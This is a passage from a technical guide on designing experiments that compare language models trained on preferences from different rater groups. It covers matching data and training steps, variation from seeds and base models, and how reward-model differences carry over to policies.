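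### When one group supplies more data

Sometimes the counts can't match because the data already exist or because one group is harder to recruit. Suppose group A supplies 6,400 pairs and group B 1,600, and training uses batches of 32 pairs. The experimenter must then choose what to equalise:

| Rule | Group A | Group B | What remains unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal passes | 1 pass, 200 updates | 1 pass, 50 updates | A's model gets four times as many updates |
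| Equal steps | 1 pass, 200 updates | 4 passes, 200 updates | B's model sees each pair four times and may memorise it |
| Equal change | Stop at a set distance from the base model | Stop at the same distance | Both updates and passes may differ |

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares preference datasets using the same settings for each model and, in most cases, one pass over the data. That suits a developer who is choosing a dataset and wants to use all of it. In a comparison of rater groups, however, a model trained on a larger pool gets more training steps, which mixes the effect of the raters with the effect of longer training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, says that DPO performance rises with training up to a point and then falls, so equal passes can stop one group's model before its peak and train another's past it.

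Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, separated the effect of the number of updates from that of data variety. They trained the language model BERT to recognise duplicate questions, then tested how well its final layer still revealed whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Accuracy fell by 29 points after training on 364,000 question pairs but by only 6 points after training on 7,000. When both versions received the same number of updates, their scores differed by 0.1 points, so the larger drop came from longer training rather than more varied questions. BERT is small by current standards and this was a classification task, but unequal updates could affect a policy in the same way.

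Equal steps are therefore usually a better default than equal passes, as long as they don't require repeating the smaller dataset many times. They also give both arms the same learning-rate schedule. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) notes that with little data, much of the learning happens during warm-up, while the learning rate is still rising. A 20-step warm-up takes up 40% of a 50-step run and 10% of a 200-step run.

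Training both policies until they have changed equally requires a definition of distance from the base model. Two models whose weights have moved equally far can differ greatly in how much their responses have changed. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) measures the change in responses by their KL divergence from the base model, estimated from eight responses to each of 256 prompts. Matching the policies on this KL divergence can remove part of the group effect, because a group with weaker preferences should move its policy less. Only the direction of the change is then left to compare.

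Reducing the larger dataset avoids the conflict between steps and passes. If group A has 80 raters and group B has 50, the experimenter draws 50 of group A's raters at random, trains on their ratings, and repeats this with new draws so that the result doesn't depend on a single sample. The draws should select whole raters, because sampling individual ratings would match the number of ratings but not the number of people. Any two draws share about 31 raters on average, so the spread between draws understates pool variance.

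The alternative is to train each group's models at several data sizes, say 400, 800 and 1,600 pairs, and compare the curves. The amount of data may explain a difference that shrinks as data are added, but it probably doesn't explain one that stays constant. The curves may rise at different rates. Shen and colleagues found that doubling the data helped some datasets much more than others, and that training on 10,000 examples from one dataset gave better results on a general benchmark than training on 140,000 from another. Kern and colleagues drew such curves for their five layouts, and one layout needed more data before its models detected hate speech acceptably. But they trained only one model at each size, so a dip in a curve could be due to an unlucky seed.

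Repeated subsampling is better for the main estimate because all its runs go into one matched comparison. Curves are worth adding at the reward-model stage, where runs take less compute, particularly when the datasets differ greatly in size. In Sana and colleagues' sortition study, the sizes differed about tenfold.

### Fairness judgments from different groups

In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) tested whether differences between groups' labels carry over to models trained on them. They showed annotators pairs of often toxic comments that differed mainly in the group mentioned, such as Muslims in one and Lutherans in the other. The annotators said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one of the two, and guessed how the average American would answer.

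The design matched the annotators' workloads well by having each of 1,000 people, half from each of two crowdsourcing platforms, judge 20 pairs. At least ten people judged each of the 1,500 pairs. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.85 times as high for annotators aged 38 and over as for younger ones, and 0.79 times as high for those with only a high school education as for graduates. Men and women hardly differed.

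The matching did not extend to the classifiers. Agis Lerner and colleagues had chosen pairs that people disagreed about, and classifiers trained on these alone did little better than chance, so they added an older dataset in which people had labelled as many pairs as they liked. Most of that dataset contained only annotators' guesses about the average American's views, so the classifiers learned those guesses rather than the annotators' own views.

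For each trait, the researchers trained BERT classifiers on each group's labels separately and on everyone's together, using 20 random splits into training, validation and test data. They tuned the batch size and number of passes for each group. The women's classifiers trained for five passes in batches of 16 and the men's for eight passes in batches of 8, so the men's received about three times as many updates per label. The paper gives conflicting figures for age. One table lists 54% of annotators as under 38, but the counts in another imply 17%, so it is unclear how unequal the two age groups' data were.

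These are the average accuracies, on a measure where guessing scores 50:

| Classifier trained on labels from | Own group's labels | Other group's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| Men | 59.8 | 62.7 |
| White annotators | 66.5 | 58.4 |
| Non-white annotators | 55.6 | 58.1 |
| Annotators 38 and over | 59.1 | 55.0 |
| Annotators under 38 | 60.5 | 62.9 |

Classifiers trained on men's labels predicted women's labels better than classifiers trained on women's labels did, and vice versa. Of the six sets of test labels, only those of white annotators and of annotators under 38 were best predicted by their own group's classifiers. Some groups' labels were easier to predict, as both classifiers in each pairing scored higher on the labels of women, white annotators and older annotators. The same was true in politics, where classifiers trained on Democrats, Republicans and independents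 all scored 62 to 64 on independents' labels and 57 to 59 on the other two groups'.

Disagreement within groups only partly explains why some groups' labels are harder to predict. By the paper's index, annotators under 38 disagreed with one another about three times as much as older annotators did, which is consistent with their labels being harder to predict. But white annotators' labels were easier to predict than non-white annotators' labels, even though white annotators disagreed with one another more.

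Agis Lerner and colleagues also compared the classifiers' accuracies on everyone's labels and found statistically significant differences by gender, race and age. But the 20 splits reused the same annotators, so these tests don't account for pool variance. Unequal data and training settings could also have contributed to the differences.

The researchers then combined the group classifiers by majority vote, giving each equal weight. The combined classifier did significantly better than the single classifier trained on all labels for 9 of 24 finer groups, such as older white Democratic women, and was never significantly worse. But combining several classifiers often helps regardless of their training data, and the researchers did not compare the result with classifiers trained on shuffled groups.

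Accuracy on a group's labels is thus a weak sign that a model has learned the group's values. If the two groups share a majority answer on every pair, and 90% of group A and 70% of group B give it, a model that always predicts that answer scores 90% on group A and 70% on group B, whichever group's labels it was trained on. Subtracting the average other-group score from the average own-group score removes much of this distortion. By that measure, the own-group advantage in the table is 2.8 points for race, less than 1 for age and −0.8 for gender. Even the race result may partly reflect a better-trained classifier gaining more from cleaner labels.

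A small advantage doesn't mean that the groups have the same values either. Suppose that two groups' majorities differ on one pair in twenty, and that 80% of each group sides with its majority. A perfect model of one group would score only three points higher on that group's labels than a perfect model of the other, because the two models would agree on the other nineteen pairs. Kern and colleagues' models also did no better on labels from their own layout, even though their predictions differed. It is more sensitive to compare the models' predictions on the pairs where the majorities differ, provided that those pairs are identified from ratings that neither model saw in training.

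## Variation from random seeds and base models

Two training runs on exactly the same ratings usually produce different models if their seeds differ. The random choices that a seed fixes depend on the stage:

| Stage | What the seed determines |
|---|---|
| Pretraining the base model | The initial values of all weights, which texts the model sees, and their order |
| Training the reward model | The initial values of the scoring layer and of any adapter, and the order of the preference pairs |
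| Training the policy with DPO | The initial values of any adapter, and the order of the preference pairs |
| Training the policy with reinforcement learning | The initial values of any adapter, the order of the prompts, and the responses that the policy samples |
| Testing the policy | The responses, if the policy samples them |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the experimenter trains while keeping the base model's weights fixed. The most common kind, LoRA, multiplies two matrices, one of which normally starts with random values and the other with zeros. Their product starts at zero, so every run begins with the same outputs, and the seed affects only how those outputs change during training. A reward model's new scoring layer usually starts with random values, so its first scores are arbitrary.

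In reinforcement learning, differences between runs can build up. Once two runs sample different responses to a prompt, they receive different scores and different updates, which make their next responses differ too.

Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee identical runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In one common 16-bit format, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048, so adding 1 twice still gives 2048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2050. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary between runs and between types of chip. The resulting small differences can grow over thousands of updates.

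Training software can often force operations to run in a fixed order, though this slows training somewhat. Repeating a seed then reproduces the earlier model and adds no information about variation. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports DPO runs with eight seeds. Two of these exactly repeated a pilot, so the paper also gives results for the other six alone.

### Reward models with the same accuracy

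Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much seeds matter for reward models. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five copies differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each size and task.

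On held-out data similar to the training data, accuracy varied little between seeds. The largest reward models for summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Those for helpful dialogue averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The researchers next used the reward models to choose responses. A policy wrote several summaries of a post, one reward model picked its favourite, and the other reward models scored the same summaries. These are the results for the largest models:

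| | The model that picked | Models with the same pretraining seed | Models with a different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the pick from 2 summaries | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| Average score of the pick from 64 summaries | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| How often they favour the same summary out of 2 | – | 86% | 78% |
| How often they favour the same summary out of 64 | – | 43% | 26% |

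Reward models with different pretraining seeds still disagreed at larger scale. The smallest models favoured the same summary out of 64 in 30% of cases, and the largest did so in 26%.

Equally accurate models can disagree this much for two reasons. Accuracy measures how many errors a model makes but not which pairs it gets wrong, so two models that are each right on 71% of pairs could disagree on as many as 58% of them. Accuracy also doesn't measure how a model scores the best of many responses, and selection favours responses that the model happens to overrate.

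A simple model shows the effect of selection. Suppose that two reward models' scores for a random summary follow a normal distribution with the same spread and a correlation of $\rho$. If the first scores a summary $k$ above the average, the second will on average score it only $\rho k$ above, because it doesn't share all of the first one's errors. The average score before any selection was 0.67. Picking from 64 summaries raised it by 2.21 according to the model that picked, and by 1.68, or 76% as much, according to models with a different pretraining seed. With only two summaries to pick from, the share was also 76%. (For models with the same pretraining seed, it was about 90% in both cases.)

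The constant share suggests that the reward models already disagreed about ordinary summaries, and that selecting from more summaries increased the effect of that disagreement. The difference between the two estimates of the gain grew from 0.15 with two summaries to 0.53 with 64.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy further from its starting point than this kind of selection does. During training on the summary task, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled new responses every 2,000 updates and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, and was lower between models with different pretraining seeds. As the policy drifted away from the rated responses, each reward model's scores depended more on how it happened to generalise.

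Differences between pretraining seeds could easily look like a group effect. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After reinforcement learning with reward models from five pretraining seeds, the share rose to roughly half for three of the seeds. If an experimenter had used one of those three for group A and one of the other two for group B, group A's raters would have seemed to like lists.

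More seeds would reveal that accident, but they don't remove errors that all the reward models share. In the summary task, for example, every reward model in the group led to much longer summaries. A shared error like this cancels in a comparison of rater groups only to the extent that it is equally strong in both arms.

### Recent measurements of seed variation

Most experimenters start from a published base model and can't change its pretraining seed, so the variation they face comes from later training stages. Measurements of the size of that variation differ widely.

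*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes three fine-tuning runs of a 36-billion-parameter model on Greek text, mostly reasoning problems. The runs differed only in their seeds, and their average scores on a Greek test were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range is about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points that the paper gives for a test of 1,000 questions. Much of the second run's lower score may reflect formatting, since that model failed to put its answer on the requested line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. The typical length of the models' reasoning varied little between runs, from 132 to 152 words.

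Other recent studies repeated preference training or reinforcement learning. In *CaveBench*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer from pictures how someone had operated an apparatus. They trained one model twice, using different seeds, with KTO, a method that learns from responses marked as good or bad rather than from pairs. The two versions scored 35.0% and 41.5% on the same 200 four-step questions, but scored the same on six-step questions. *PRIOR* (2026) compares two starting points for reinforcement learning on questions about images. *DiaWhisper-DPO* (2026) covers a speech model that transcribes clinical interviews and labels who is speaking. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports runs that shared every training stage except the last.

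The table gives the standard deviation between runs in percentage points, calculated where necessary from the published scores or intervals:

| Study | What differed between runs | Runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | Adapter weights and data order | 3 | 4.4 |
| *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* | Seed for DPO | 6 | 1.2, 2.4 and 7.2 on three tasks |
| Lin and colleagues | Seed for KTO | 2 | 4.6 on four-step questions, 0 on six-step questions |
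| *PRIOR* | Seed for reinforcement learning | 3 per arm | 0.2 in one arm, 1.1 in the other |
| *DiaWhisper-DPO* | Training seed | 3 | 20.5 before DPO, 0.2 after it |
| *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* | Seed for the last stage only | 3 | 1.0 |

An experimenter can't apply a figure from this table to rater pools, because the spread depends on the behaviour tested and on which training stages are repeated. The same DPO runs had a spread six times as large on one task as on another. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* notes that its figure doesn't cover the whole training process, because all the runs started from one partly trained model.

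These estimates are rough because, with three runs and normally distributed results, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half the estimate to six times it. Even the difference in spread between the two arms in *PRIOR* may be due to chance, since a ratio at least that large would arise about 6% of the time if the true spreads were equal.

Combining many small sets of runs gives a better estimate. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) does this for an outcome close to the one in the running example, how far a model agrees with Democratic positions. The study repeated five kinds of training on three base models with three seeds each, across eleven mixtures of training data. It then combined the standard deviations $s_i$ from the $K$ mixtures as

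$$s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}s_i^2}.$$

DPO had the lowest seed variation on all three base models. That is encouraging for DPO-based comparisons of political groups, though it doesn't show how much the results would vary with new raters. The same formula works for rater pools. Eight pools with two seeds each would narrow the range for the true standard deviation across seeds to between about 0.7 and 1.9 times the estimate, if seed variation is similar in every pool.

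Resampling the training data measures a different source of variation, the choice of data. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) fine-tuned a model on five samples of artificial documents. Any two samples shared 81–84% of their documents, so the spread between the resulting models is a lower bound on the variation from choosing documents. If each document has a small, independent effect, models trained on two samples with that much overlap will differ about 0.4 times as much as models trained on two samples with no shared documents. The test didn't cover variation from the training seed.

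### Preferences that come from the base model

Reward models trained from different base models differ in more than their random seeds. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference data with the same settings. They then had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

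Llama's reward model ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", higher than Gemma's did, while Gemma's ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "family", higher. The base models' word probabilities showed the same difference before any reward training, which suggests it came from pretraining.

Training on preference data narrowed the gap but did not reliably close it. In a run on about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next few, and then stayed roughly constant for the last two-thirds of training. Christian and colleagues also trained reward models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The gap shrank with more data, and closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from those built on Llama after training on 106,000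 pairs.

A clear gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method deliberately preserved more of the base model, so the result may not apply to ordinary training. Christian and colleagues fixed the seeds in their experiments, which makes their results easier to reproduce but doesn't show how much of the change between data sizes was noise. Their training experiments also used only one question, although the broader difference between Llama and Gemma appeared across 54 questions in ten existing reward models.

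A rater pool will probably supply far fewer pairs than these datasets contain. For example, 50 raters who each judge 26 pairs supply 1,300, a tenth of the smallest amount the researchers tested. The base model could therefore strongly influence the reward model, so it must be the same in every arm.

An experimenter who uses several base models should train each one the same number of times in every arm. Suppose that liberal ratings lead to refusal rates of 14% on base model X and 8% on Y, and conservative ratings to 12% and 6%. The effect is two percentage points on either base model. But if three of the four liberal runs use X and three of the four conservative runs use Y, the averages are 12.5% and 7.5%, a difference of five points. Comparing the groups within each base model and then averaging the differences gives the correct effect of two points. If the reward model and the policy use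 different base models, both have to match across the arms.

Even with matching, the effect may differ between base models. If liberal ratings raised refusals by four points on X and not at all on Y, the average of two points would describe neither, so a study should report the results for each base model separately. One of the end-to-end studies described later covers seven base models.

### Pairing seeds across arms

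Seeds can be matched in a similar way. The experimenter trains one model for each group with seed 1, takes the difference between them, and repeats this with seed 2 and so on. If runs in each arm have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ because of the seed, and the deviations of runs with the same seed have a correlation of $\rho$ across arms, the variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(e_A-e_B) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

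With a correlation of zero, pairing has no effect on this noise. With a correlation of one, all of it cancels.

In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), pairing runs by seed cancelled most of the variation between seeds. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with two reinforcement learning methods, using the same three seeds for each. The methods' average scores on mathematics tests had standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.60 points between seeds. If the seeds had affected each method independently, the difference between the methods would have had a standard deviation of about 0.76 points. But the second method was ahead by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points in the three pairs, a standard deviation of only 0.17. For a 7-billion-parameter model, pairing reduced the standard deviation of the difference from 0.59 to 0.26. Each of these estimates comes from three pairs of runs, so pairing could help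 much less in another experiment.

Pairing should work best for rater pools when both pools judge the same items. The same seed can then give both runs the same initial weights and item order, so that only the labels differ. If the datasets have different lengths, the same seed will shuffle them differently. Reinforcement learning can also weaken the pairing, because the two policies soon generate different responses. An unstable run, such as the one that scored 68.7 on the Greek test, may fail in one arm but not the other.

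The benefit also has to outweigh a statistical cost. *Beyond Binary Preferences* pairs three runs of each method by both training seed and data-order seed, and calculates a 95% interval for the average difference $\bar d$ as

$$\bar d \pm 4.30\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{3}},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the three differences. The multiplier is large because three differences give little information about their own spread. An unpaired comparison of three runs per arm would use 2.78. Pairing therefore tends to give a narrower interval only if $\rho$ is above roughly 0.6. With ten runs per arm, a correlation of about 0.15 is enough. The paper notes that three runs are too few to check the assumption behind such an interval. The experimenter should choose between the paired and unpaired analysis before seeing the results, since choosing the narrower interval afterwards would overstate the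 precision.

Sharing a starting point can also cancel variation from earlier stages of training. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared each DPO model with the model it was trained from. Across five seeds, the average gain was 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.010. To compare rater groups, the experimenter could prepare a new starting model for each seed and train both groups' policies from it. The result would then cover more than one starting model, and much of the variation between them could still cancel.

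Pairing seeds does not reduce pool variance. Suppose the standard deviation of refusal rates is 1.5 points between pools and 0.5 points between seeds. Together, these give the difference between one liberal model and one conservative model a standard deviation of 2.24 points. Perfect pairing would reduce it only to 2.12.

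## How a difference between reward models reaches the policy

In theory, the gap between two rewards fixes how much training changes the policy. In the ideal solution given earlier, each response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so the odds between two responses are

$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\; e^{d/\beta},$$

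where $d$ is the reward gap in favour of response 1. In the earlier example, 70% of group A and 40% of group B prefer response 1, so the gaps are 0.85 and −0.41. At $\beta=1$, training multiplies the odds of response 1 by 2.33 in group A's arm and by 0.67 in group B's. At $\beta=0.5$, it multiplies them by 5.44 and 0.44. The raters and reward models are the same in both cases, but the policies end up further apart.

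### Comparing arms that are optimized equally hard

Suppose that the starting model writes each of the two responses half the time. The table shows how often the ideal policy writes response 1, depending on the share of the group that prefers it:

| $\beta$ | 70% prefer it | 40% prefer it | 80% prefer it | 60% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 45% | 67% | 55% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
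| 0.5 | 84% | 31% | 94% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 2% | 100% | 98% |

For the 70% and 40% groups, whose majorities disagree, lowering $\beta$ widens the difference between the policies from 15 points to 98. For the 80% and 60% groups, whose majorities agree, the difference grows from 12 points to 25 and then shrinks to 2, because both policies eventually write response 1 almost every time. A group effect measured at one value of $\beta$ may therefore be much larger or smaller at another, so both arms need the same value.

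Using the same $\beta$ doesn't make two policies comparable if their rewards are on different scales, since halving every reward gap has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Careless labelling can shrink reward gaps. The 10% of flipped labels that shrank a gap from 1.39 to 1.05 would have the same effect on that pair as raising $\beta$ by about a third. Rescaling each reward model to the same spread fixes the mismatch, but it also removes any real difference in how much raters agree within each group.

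Policies trained with the same $\beta$ can also move different distances from the starting model. At $\beta=1$, group A's policy in the example has a KL divergence of 0.082 from the starting model and group B's has 0.020, because a 70–30 split is more lopsided than a 40–60 one. To move group B's policy as far as group A's, the experimenter would have to lower its $\beta$ to 0.48. Group B's policy would then write response 1 in 30% of cases, and the two policies would differ by 40 percentage points instead of 30.

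Policies compared at the same KL divergence from the starting model can differ only in the direction of their change. An experimenter can report results at both equal $\beta$ and equal divergence by saving copies of each policy during training and plotting its behaviour against its KL divergence, much as Eisenstein and colleagues plotted reward. If the arms differ at equal $\beta$ but their curves coincide, both policies have changed in the same way, but one has changed more.

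### Why real training departs from the formula

In the formula, a reward model's errors affect the policy in exactly the same way as its raters' preferences. Suppose that group B's reward model overrates lists by 0.5, although its raters don't care about lists. This error would multiply the ideal policy's odds of writing a list by 1.65 at $\beta=1$ and by 148 at $\beta=0.1$. Even reward models that differ only in their seeds make different errors of this kind, and these errors carry over to the policies trained on them.

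All the reward models for a task share some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to summarise news articles and rewarded summaries that the article supported. The policies drifted towards short summaries with few numbers, which are hard to get wrong. An arm that moves further from its starting point will show more of this drift even if both groups dislike vague summaries equally.

Training also stops before it reaches the ideal solution, so the speed of learning matters. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that speed depends on the spread of the rewards. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if it scores above the policy's other responses to the same prompt. If all the likely responses score about the same, training has almost nothing to act on. The relevant quantity is the reward variance,

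$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

which is half the average squared gap between two responses that the policy writes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, with the other quantities in their bound held fixed.

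In the two-response example, the reward variance for the starting model is $d^2/4$, which is 0.18 for group A, 0.04 for group B, and 0.01 for the merged raters, whose preferences nearly cancel. When a group's members disagree with one another, its policy will therefore tend to change slowly. After the same number of updates, that policy may still resemble the starting model, and an experimenter could mistake this for evidence that the group prefers the starting model's style.

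To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a simulated rater whose true preferences they knew. They trained five reward models on its choices, varying the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the policy's starting model. A sixth reward model ranked every response as the simulated rater did but gave scores that were closer together. They put all the rewards on a common scale and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy three times with each reward model, and also with the simulated rater's scores.

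| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting model's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the starting model's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
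| Simulated rater | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the rise in the simulated rater's scores. Accuracy on the starting model's responses correlated at −0.28 with the rise in the rater's scores, while the average of reward variance and overall accuracy correlated at 0.94. Training on the perfectly accurate model with compressed scores improved the policy more slowly than training on less accurate models. Over the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the simulated rater's scores faster than training on those scores directly.

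These correlations come from a few reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy is not a general rule. Accuracy also mattered more as training continued. With imperfect reward models, the simulated rater's scores levelled off sooner and could fall. At a given score, policies trained with accurate reward models had usually moved less far from their starting point.

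Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues paired four public reward models with several starting policies and found that which reward model gave the best result depended on the policy. A difference between rater groups could likewise appear quickly with one base model and slowly with another. Measuring each arm's reward variance before policy training takes only a few scored responses per prompt. If the variances differ, the experimenter should compare the arms at several points in training.

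### Several reward models per pool, several policies per reward model

When two policies differ, the cause may lie in either training stage. The run deviation $e$ from the earlier equation splits into a part for the reward model's seed and a part for the policy's seed:

$$Y = \mu_{\text{group}} + u_{\text{pool}} + e_{\text{reward}} + e_{\text{policy}}.$$

A crossed layout can separate these parts. The experimenter trains several reward models on each pool's ratings and several policies with each reward model, using the same set of seeds throughout.

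| Comparison | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|
| Two policies from one reward model | Policy seed |
| Average policies of two reward models from one pool | Reward-model seed |
| Average policies of two pools from one group | Raters drawn |
| Average policies of the two groups | Group |

Each average includes some variation from the rows above it. Suppose that refusal rates have a standard deviation of 0.6 points between policies from one reward model, and that averages of two such policies have a standard deviation of 1.1 points between reward models from one pool. Policy seeds account for $0.6^2/2=0.18$ of the variance of 1.21 between those averages. The remaining 1.03 comes from the reward models and corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.0 points. The experimenter would then gain more from training extra reward models than from training extra policies with the existing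 ones.

The layout takes a lot of compute. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that most of its policy runs with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, each took about 48 hours on 32 high-end graphics processors. Eight pools with two reward models each and two policies per reward model would need 32 such runs, or about 49,000 processor-hours. RLOO, the algorithm that Razin and colleagues used, needs considerably less compute. The experimenter can also save compute by training extra reward models for every pool but extra policies for only a few of them, enough to estimate the policy-seed variation.

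Instead of running reinforcement learning, one can have the reward model pick the best of several responses from the starting model, which takes less compute. The choice depends only on how the responses rank, so compressed scores don't affect it. But a reward gap of 0.20 decides the choice as fully as a gap of 2, so selection acts like a very small $\beta$ among the available responses and can exaggerate a weak preference. It also can't show how a policy behaves once it writes text unlike the starting model's.

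### Cross-scoring

Cross-scoring tests whether each arm's policy suits its own group better than the other group. Each reward model scores the responses of both policies to the same new prompts. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Group A's reward model | Group B's reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's policy | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Group B's policy | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Only comparisons within a column are informative, because the overall level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. Group A's policy leads by 0.4 on its own group's reward model and trails by 0.3 on the other, so the average own-group advantage is 0.35. If group A's policy had led on both reward models, it might just have been the better-trained model.

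Averaging the columns requires a common scale. If group B's reward model produced score gaps twice as large as the others' gaps, its column would count twice as much. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), a study of reward models for images, rescales each model's scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one within each dataset. For rater pools, a suitable reference for rescaling is a fixed set of responses from the starting model, with each prompt's average score subtracted first. Using each policy's own responses as its reference would erase the gains the experimenter wants to measure.

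*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses a similar test, in which one reward model guides the responses and another, trained on different preference data, scores them. It also has three reward models rank the same ten responses to each prompt and examines how they order the 45 possible pairs. Counting the pairs that two reward models order differently works even if their scores are on different scales, but it ignores how far apart the scores are.

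Even without a group effect, a policy will usually score highest on the reward model that trained it, because it has also learned that model's errors. The same pattern would appear with two reward models trained on random halves of one group. With four pools per group, the experimenter can leave the reward model that trained each policy out of that policy's scoring. For the policy from pool A1, the own-group score then comes from the reward models of A2, A3 and A4, and the other-group score from those of B1 to B4. Any own-group advantage that remains reflects preferences that group A's pools share and group B's don't.

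DPO makes several of these checks harder because it has no separate reward model. An experimenter can't measure reward variance before policy training, and can't train several policies from the same rewards to distinguish variation in learning the preferences from variation in changing the policy. A DPO policy implies a reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which could score another arm's responses, but the scorer is then also one of the policies under test. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* uses DPO for its demographic groups and scores the results with a general-purpose judge model. An experimenter who prefers DPO because it takes less compute can still train reward models on the same pairs and use them only for cross-scoring.

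### Groups constructed to disagree

Some researchers have trained a reward model for each group and then a policy, but they constructed the groups themselves. An early example is *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which sorts raters into groups by repeatedly assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices and retraining the reward models on the new groups. It then trains a single policy, using at each step the reward model of the group that currently has the lowest average reward.

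In the larger experiment, GPT-4 played the raters, following a different written preference for each group. Chakraborty and colleagues first trained one reward model on everyone's choices while varying the ratio of the groups. They then trained 7-billion-parameter policies and had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with the starting model's, according to each group's preference. These are the results for one of three pairs of groups:

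| Training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, ratio 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin, one reward model per group | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

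At a ratio of 10:1, the shared reward model ranked more than half of the minority's pairs wrongly, and the policy satisfied the minority less than the starting model had. The win rates have no error bars and come from 50 prompts, so each has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The minority also did better under MaxMin than at 10:1 in the other two pairs of groups, by 10 and 11 points, so the direction of the difference is more credible than any single figure.

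A separate reward model helps a small group only if the group has enough data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) added a layer that learns from everyone's choices, followed by a separate output for each group, so that preferences the groups have in common don't have to be learned from the minority's data alone. Formulas generated the preferences used in the experiments. For film reviews, the majority wanted short text, while the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. For school mathematics, correctness made up 20% of both scores, and the other 80% was brevity for the majority and step-by-step explanation for the minority.

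The table gives the minority's average score for each policy. The number in brackets is the share of responses that scored higher than those of a policy trained directly on the formulas.

| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 (21%) | 0.687 (25%) | 0.239 (20%) | 0.310 (30%) |
| 5% | 0.628 (25%) | 0.690 (26%) | 0.137 (5%) | 0.288 (25%) |
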